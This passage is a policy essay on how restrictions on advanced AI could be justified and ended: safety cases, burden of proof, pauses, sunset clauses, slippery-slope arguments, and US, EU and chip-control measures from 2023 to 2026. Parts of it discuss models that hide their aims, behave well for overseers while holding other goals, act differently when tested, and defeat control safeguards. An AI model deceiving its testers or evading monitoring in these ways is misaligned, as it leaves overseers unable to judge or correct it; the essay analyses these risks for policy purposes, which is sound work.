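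A developer might start with the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe during the next year while customers use it through the company's own service. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence. It has three main ways to argue:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The evidence comes from tests of dangerous abilities.
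- **Control:** monitoring and other safeguards would stop it. The evidence comes from exercises in which people or other models try to defeat the safeguards.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model would not try. The evidence comes from its behaviour, its training and its internal workings.

Developers lose the argument from inability as their models improve, and since the break-ins of 2026 they can hardly claim that their models are unable to hack. An argument from control can succeed even if a model has bad aims, as long as testers attack the safeguards as cleverly as the model would. Human testers probably could not match a superintelligence, so its developer would have to show that it was trustworthy.

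If a model can hide misbehaviour, it is very hard to show that the model is trustworthy. In the 2023 debate, Belrose thought developers' success in making language models behave suggested that alignment was going fairly well. Others, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, replied that a model might say nice things to the people in charge of it while secretly having different goals. On this view, good behaviour is no evidence about whether a model is truly aligned, and might even be a reason to worry.

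The reply goes too far if it means that no behaviour could ever be reassuring. Before a test, our estimate of the danger should be an average of the estimates we would hold after each possible result:

P(danger) = P(danger | good result) × P(good result) + P(danger | bad result) × P(bad result).

If a bad test result would raise the estimated risk, a good result must lower it. But, as with tests for hidden abilities, the reduction may be very small if a deceptive model would almost always pass. People who want a restriction's end to depend on evidence therefore need tests that a deceptive model would often fail.

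Combining several arguments reduces risk less than it seems to if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a catastrophe can happen only if all three are wrong. If the errors are independent, the risk is 0.1%. But if there is also a 2% chance that the model can deceive the testers well enough to defeat all three at once, the risk is about 2.1%.

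Safety cases can also mislead the people who write them. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, which undermined the safety case. An AI company with billions of dollars of sales awaiting approval would have a strong motive to make the same assumption, so the regulator would need its own experts and access to the model.

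### Who has to prove what

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. As with the marginal risk test for open weights, who bears that burden can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose the best available evidence puts the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe between 1% and 10%. The restriction stays if the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%, but it ends if the government has to show that the chance is above 10%.

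There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They know most about their systems and profit from them, while most of the people at risk have not agreed to the risk. Drug makers already have to show that their products are safe before selling them. Scher and colleagues add that governments routinely impose strict safeguards, for example on nuclear power, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. Bengio's contrast between delay and extinction also applies, because a government that lifts a restriction too early may be unable to correct the mistake.

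Critics reply that a developer can never finish proving that a model has no hidden aims, whereas a drug company can finish a trial, and that this standard ignores the dangers of continuing the restriction. Alexander wrote in 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of AI destroying the world. But he put the chance at more than 50% that, if humanity never built advanced AI, within a century we would be either sliding into severe decline or dead, most likely from engineered diseases. Both figures are guesses, and a decline would be less bad than extinction. His argument counts heavily against a restriction that nobody can end, though he concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could still be worthwhile because they would not add much to the risk of collapse.

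The burden of proof could fall on different sides for different decisions. The government could be required to justify the general restriction whenever it wanted to extend it, and a developer to justify any particular system above a stated level of capability. This might be acceptable to more people than the public argument suggests. David Manheim, who supported a pause in the 2023 debate, thought afterwards that most people who are pessimistic about alignment are open to evidence that specific systems are safe. But they would have to accept a standard that some real system could meet, which rules out Bengio's standard of an "infinitesimal" chance of extinction.

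### Fixed dates and stored-up computing power

A restriction with a fixed end date expires without anyone having to prove anything. The usual objection is that the date is arbitrary, since AI does not become safe just because six months have passed. According to Alexander, the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although thousands had signed the letter calling for a pause. Most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

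An end date can be better justified. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which starts just before developers would build dangerous AI and lasts slightly less than their lead over less careful rivals. This gives safety researchers the most time without letting the rivals take the lead. Its supporters admit that we might not know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. They suggest being very conservative about both, which could mean starting and ending the pause early.

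Rivals also affect whether anyone would agree to a date. According to the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. Both would have a reason to resume early if a rival refused to pause or broke the agreement. The Sanders-Casar pause would apply in the United States whatever other countries did, and Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry object to it for this reason.

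Another objection to a pause, often called the *compute overhang* objection, is that hardware keeps improving during it. Alexander explains that when the pause ends, companies would rush to build models using all the computing power available by then. AI would then improve in one large jump instead of many small steps. Small steps are probably safer, because developers can find and fix problems in relatively simple systems first.

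The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the computing power available to companies kept growing at that rate during a pause, they could train a model with 2.2 times as much after six months and 3,125 times as much after five years. The second figure is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models. But they would still want many chips to run existing models for customers, so they could accumulate a great deal of computing power during a long pause.

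Governments could instead raise the limit gradually. Suppose that after a five-year pause they let the largest training run grow fivefold every six months, while the computing power available to companies kept growing fivefold a year. The limit would take another five years to catch up. A safe exit might therefore take as long as the pause, and a legislature that had promised to end all restrictions on one date would have to break its promise or accept a sudden jump in the size of training runs. Governments could avoid most of this problem by also limiting chip production, as MIRI's treaty would allow, but that would add another restriction. Belrose warned that countries outside the pause could also make a gradual exit difficult, because political pressure to end the pause at once would grow as those countries caught up.

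### Automatic expiry, renewal and published criteria

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators could combine one with an evidence-based condition. For example, a law imposing a pause might expire after two years unless renewed for another two, and require the government to publish in advance what it would accept as evidence of safety.

The main advantage of automatic expiry is that deadlock would end the restriction instead of prolonging it, because supporters would have to win a new vote every two years. But the president and 34 senators who could keep the data-centre moratorium in force could end the pause by blocking its renewal, even if the danger had grown. People who think a single lapse could be fatal will object to that.

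Suppose the legislature votes every two years on whether to renew the pause, with a 90% chance of renewal each time. To last thirty years, the pause has to survive 14 votes, and its chance of doing so is 0.9^14, or about 23%. If the chance of renewal at each vote is 99%, the chance of lasting thirty years rises to about 87%. Supporters who believe that safety research needs thirty years would find 23% alarming, while critics could reasonably regard 87% as close to a permanent ban.

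The published criteria are supposed to make the votes depend on evidence. A useful criterion would require a test that researchers can repeat many times, which they can't do with the alignment of successive generations of models. One team could train models with hidden aims, and a second could try to identify which models had them and what the aims were. If the second team succeeded with all 60 such models, its failure rate for models of that kind would be below about 5% by the rule of thumb. Both sides could agree on the required score before seeing any results.

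Tests that find planted aims might not find aims that arise by themselves during training. Those might be harder to detect, and a much more capable model might hide them better. The legislature could ask for new tests each time it raised the ceiling on capability, but it could not test a superintelligence before somebody built one. Someone would still have to judge whether success with weaker systems was good enough, and legislators could still disregard the results when they voted.

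Legislators could make a lapse less dangerous by letting the restriction expire in stages. If they failed to renew a pause, licensing could replace it, with a limit on training that rose every six months, followed by a disclosure requirement alone. Phasing out the restriction would reduce the sudden jump in training made possible by computing power accumulated during the pause, and would give a new legislature time to respond if something went wrong. A phased expiry would be harder to arrange in a treaty, because each country would know the expiry date and could secretly prepare to move faster than the schedule allowed.

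## What happened to AI restrictions between 2023 and 2026

An expiry date does little to limit a restriction if legislators tighten it before that date. Critics expect them to do so because they think each measure makes a stricter one easier to pass, whatever limits it contains. By December 2026, governments had been making rules for advanced AI for about three years, just long enough to begin testing that prediction.

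### How one restriction can lead to another

The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that a line between a mild measure and a severe one may be principled and still have no effect on how people vote. So he thinks that asking for a principled difference, as Scalia did between health insurance and broccoli, misses the danger. We should instead ask whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there.

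Volokh describes several ways the first measure can make the second more likely, one of which is by making it easier to carry out. If a government doesn't know who owns guns, it can confiscate them only by searching every home or relying on informers. A register of owners removes most of that difficulty. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, although Volokh says we can't be sure that registration helped cause it.

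He illustrates the point with a hypothetical vote on street cameras, in which 20% of voters oppose cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. In each of the last two groups, 30% think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, while one for cameras alone would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, their cost is no longer a reason to oppose face recognition, which now gets 60%. The people who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the face recognition they opposed, even though nobody changed their mind about privacy.

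Enforcement can have a similar effect. Some people who think a ban is slightly unwise will still support harsh penalties once it exists, because they dislike seeing people ignore the law. People without firm opinions may also take a law's existence as a sign that its purpose is sound. Volokh suspects that this happens more often with complicated subjects, where people defer to experts, and AI is such a subject. Finally, a movement that wins one vote looks stronger, so legislators become less willing to oppose it on the next.

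Volokh doesn't think a slippery slope is always a good reason to reject a measure. In the gun example, he finds only the mechanisms involving cost and search powers fairly plausible, and he notes that a first measure sometimes makes the second less likely. He also argues that a firm barrier against the severe measure can help the mild one pass. For example, some opponents of a register of AI chips might accept one if the law also barred officials from monitoring home computers.

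The economic historian Robert Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, describes a related pattern that he calls a ratchet. In normal times, opposing interest groups block most proposals. In a crisis, the public demands that the government do something, and officials put forward plans they already had. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of its new powers but keeps more power than it would have had if its earlier growth had continued. His main historical examples are the two world wars and the Great Depression, according to the Hoover Institution's summary.

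Higgs says the pattern depends on a public that looks to the government first in an emergency. It is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how much the government would have grown without the crisis. But it describes some AI proposals well. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander writes that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A immediately, but its supporters hope to spread the idea now so that it is available when the danger becomes obvious, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. This is sensible preparation, but if Higgs is right, governments would adopt the plan when they were least inclined to examine its limits.

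### Rules for the largest models

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that set the first major US rule for advanced AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and size. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 11.6 days.

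The order did not forbid any training. Biden justified the reports by citing three dangers: that AI would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. He relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. He also directed officials to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. For that rule, he relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

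This closely fits Higgs's account of emergency powers that outlast the emergency. The register of clusters also resembles Volokh's register of guns, because a government that knew where every large cluster was could enforce a compute cap much more easily. But no cap followed, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told agencies to find any action taken under Biden's order that might obstruct American dominance in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. Because the order didn't need a new law from Congress, Biden could issue it quickly and Trump could undo it just as quickly.

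California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would have needed to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation and warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

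Newsom's objection shows that even opponents of a restriction can create pressure to widen it, which makes it harder for a compute threshold to serve as a limit. Supporters of SB 1047 could cite the threshold as proof that the bill left small developers alone, but Newsom considered it a defect because smaller, specialised systems might also be dangerous.

After the veto, one of SB 1047's co-sponsors said the bill had inspired a national movement that was "just getting started", according to a California State Senate press release. Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The new law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.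 Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must report an incident within 15 days, according to BillTrack50.

Some supporters of regulation soon wanted more. Two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The legislature also anticipated a wider law. It declared in the bill's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Critics can fairly say that the restriction came with a proposal to extend it, though an extension would require another vote and the finding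 ties it to a change in the risk.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

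In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to work towards preempting or penalising burdensome state AI laws, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), a federal bill proposed in 2026 would require independent audits of the most advanced developers but override state laws on how companies develop models. Volokh recommends compromises like this, in which each side gains and loses something, because neither side then looks strong enough to win whatever it asks for next.

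The European Union set a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute or change the threshold. These duties began in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the 10^25 threshold unchanged but would give makers of products such as medical devices until August 2028 to comply with the high-risk rules.

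A fixed threshold can still spread. If a developer's largest training run is a tenth of the threshold and grows fivefold a year, the developer will cross the threshold after

ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years.

Very few models had reached 10^25 FLOP when European negotiators agreed on that threshold in December 2023, but training runs of that size have since become routine for leading companies. As a result, the law now covers more models without any vote to extend it. California's revenue requirement partly prevents this expansion, because a small company that crosses the computing threshold does not take on the full set of duties.

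### Chip controls and rivalry with China

The rules on selling AI chips to China have been expanding for longer. The United States introduced them in October 2022, mainly to slow China's development of military AI. Nvidia then designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just outside the limits, and a year later officials changed the limits to cover them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the changes as closing loopholes and mentions press reports that officials expected to update the rules at least once a year.

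The 2023 package also required a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) confirms that this requirement remains in force. But Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, which requires a licence from 19 November 2026 for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

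This is the best example so far of the escalation that Haldar predicted. The restrictions have taken four years to extend from chip sales to chip rentals, and the government has not gone on to monitor ordinary processors or electricity use.

The controls have also loosened. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a "diffusion" rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, although nobody can undo their release.

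In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. It promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described possible replacements ranging from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls on a few places where smuggling was common.

The January 2026 rule is harder to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to refuse by default any application to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers these applications case by case if the applicant meets strict conditions. The rule's text requires a laboratory to test every shipment. The buyer must check its customers' identities,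 and the applicant must list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

Alexander cites these conditions as evidence that the government has already gone further than Plan A in some respects. He is right about the amount of checking, but the government imposed it in return for allowing sales it would otherwise have refused, so monitoring grew as the prohibition shrank. The monitoring may be connected to the November rule through Volokh's first mechanism, since officials who know who is using chips remotely can restrict remote use more easily. But the loophole was well known before January, and the November rule might have appeared anyway.

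ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the total performance of the chips exported to China also may not exceed 50% of what the seller ships to American customers. This limit suggests that the chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead rather than to prevent dangerous AI, because China may buy more whenever American companies do.

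### The order of June 2026 and the withdrawal of two models

Trump postponed signing an early draft of his own order on advanced models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final version reduced the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. Under the order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

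The order includes an explicit limit, a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit system for AI models. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a system anyway without authority from Congress, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. One opponent of the order, writing in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, still thought it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

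Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that later in June, under government pressure, OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that federal officials had vetted. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS).

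The government did not technically break the limit in its own order, because the clause covers only the powers in that section, and officials used a different one. The order's opponent was roughly right about where policy was going but wrong about how it would get there. PYMNTS notes that the government imposed the export controls before it had implemented the order, so the new testing system can't have made them easier. Officials already had export controls available, which the United States had developed largely to keep technology from foreign rivals. Anyone who wants a limiting clause to hold has to consider every law that officials could use to reach the same result.

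People who disagree about the risk should still be able to apply a limit. The order's threshold also fails this test, because it is classified and outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed it. They can't easily check the later arrangements either, since the administration reportedly finalised its voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

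Alexander reports that the government let Fable return after Anthropic promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism. He thinks the informal practice now is for companies to hold back a powerful model until they can show the government that its safeguards are good enough. This looks like a small example of Higgs's ratchet, because the ban ended after 19 days but companies were under more supervision afterward than they had been in May. Models were also getting much better at hacking, though, so supervision might have increased even without the ban.

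In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that an administration able to block a release could demand concessions unrelated to safety, including restrictions on speech. Ball similarly worries about the government deciding what counts as an aligned AI, and he writes in his 2026 essay *2023* that recent government actions against the AI industry confirmed many of his fears. The promises that Alexander describes do concern safety, so the Fable case is weak evidence for the think tank's warning. But if later conditions stay secret, it will be hard to tell whether they concern safety too. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, the situation where such demands would be easiest to make.

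### Which measures grew

The table sorts the main measures by their primary justification. Several had more than one. Biden's order, for example, covered cyberattacks as well as loss of control.

| Measure | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly unobserved catastrophe** | | |
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Lapsed: Trump revoked it within 15 months |
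| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Failed: Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | In force, but weaker than SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Shrank before Hochul signed it |
| EU rules on systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Unchanged, but cover more models each year |
| **Mainly misuse, observed or demonstrated** | | |
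| June 2026 order | Classified test of hacking ability | Grew informally into something like licensing |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | None published | Lapsed after 19 days |
| **Mainly rivalry with China** | | |
| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Chip performance | Grew, then partly loosened |
| Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations for closed weights; chip performance | Abandoned before companies had to comply |
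| January 2026 chip rule | Chip performance; 50% of US shipments | Allowed more sales with more monitoring |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Significant computing power for Chinese companies | New, and extends the earlier controls |

The June measures fall under misuse, even though they were partly preventive, because hackers had already used AI in real attacks. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to automate much of a hacking campaign. Officials in 2026 were responding to an ability that models had demonstrated. Congress has also found it easier to legislate about observed harm. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) is a selective list of bills, updated in June. The only one that had become law was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without the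 subject's consent.

No measure based mainly on an unobserved catastrophe has become stricter since it was adopted. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that a government that accepts the lead-time argument once will keep adding restrictions. Advocates' demands became more severe, from a six-month pause in 2023 to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in 2026, but legislators have not enacted them. Restrictions have expanded more because of rivalry with China and demonstrated hacking than because of fear of extinction.

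Critics reasonably reply that a government power adopted for one reason can be used for another. The government withdrew Anthropic's models with a tool it also uses against China. A future administration that did fear extinction could use the same tool, along with the customer checks and lists of remote users that the chip rules now require. Sorting measures by their original purpose can therefore make the growth in government power look smaller than it is.

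### Genetic engineering and the Patriot Act

Two older cases show that precautions are sometimes relaxed, and suggest why. In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms. They feared that someone might create a dangerous microbe, although nobody had yet been harmed. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments they judged more dangerous. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis for the research it funded.

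The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special containment. Researchers had tested the danger directly. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a virus that infects mice into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the viral DNA carried this way was far less infectious than the virus itself. The guidelines were also easier to relax because they weren't law. Congress considered making them law but never did, so the NIH could revise them as the evidence came in.

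Asilomar is therefore a counterexample to the claim that restrictions on an unobserved risk never shrink. Governments might repeat its success with some AI risks, such as the risk that a model helps novices with laboratory work. It would be much harder with hidden aims, because a model, unlike a bacterium, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The biologists also wanted to do the research they had restricted, so they had a strong reason to find out whether it was safe. AI companies have the same incentive, but an agency whose budget depends on a restriction may not.

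The Patriot Act is a less encouraging case. Congress passed it in October 2001, six weeks after the 11 September attacks. Higgs says it consisted mostly of provisions the Department of Justice had long wanted. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed the other two, along with a related power from 2004.

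One of the two let investigators demand business records. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was using this power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 but renewed the power itself. In March 2020, the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and all three remaining powers lapsed, although investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

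Expiry dates removed two of the original 16 provisions after more than 18 years. They lapsed through deadlock, as a sunset clause is meant to allow, but Congress had already removed that protection from most of the provisions by making them permanent. Secrecy also delayed reform, since the public couldn't object to a use of the law that it didn't know about. The June 2026 framework is the most similar of the AI measures, because the NSA runs its central test and the details are classified.

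### How much three years can settle

Governments have adopted four measures justified mainly by the risk of catastrophes that no one has yet observed: Biden's executive order, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules on systemic risk. None has since become stricter. If each had the same independent chance *p* of becoming stricter by now, the chance that none would have done so is (1 − *p*)^4, which falls to 5% only when *p* is about 53%. These four cases are therefore compatible with a chance as high as one in two that such a measure would have become stricter by now.

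Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because New York's law has not taken effect and SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months. The American cases are also not independent, because the same president revoked Biden's order, abandoned the diffusion rule and opposed state laws. If he had lost the 2024 election, officials might have kept the reporting requirement and lowered its threshold. The record partly reflects one administration's opposition to regulation, which would have worked against a slippery slope even if the mechanisms that produce one were strong.

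The measures that did grow are just as hard to interpret. Volokh counts a sequence of measures as a slippery slope only if the first makes the second more likely. New evidence of danger can produce the same sequence even if the first rule did not make the second more likely, and AI hacking abilities improved quickly in the months before the government acted in June 2026. A clearer case for the critics would be a rule that officials tightened when neither the technology nor their knowledge of it had changed much.

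From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the legislature should update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If legislators widen the definitions after a smaller company's model causes a serious incident, they will be doing what the bill's findings said they might. If they widen them without any such evidence, critics will have an example of restrictions expanding without evidence, which they lacked in the first three years.
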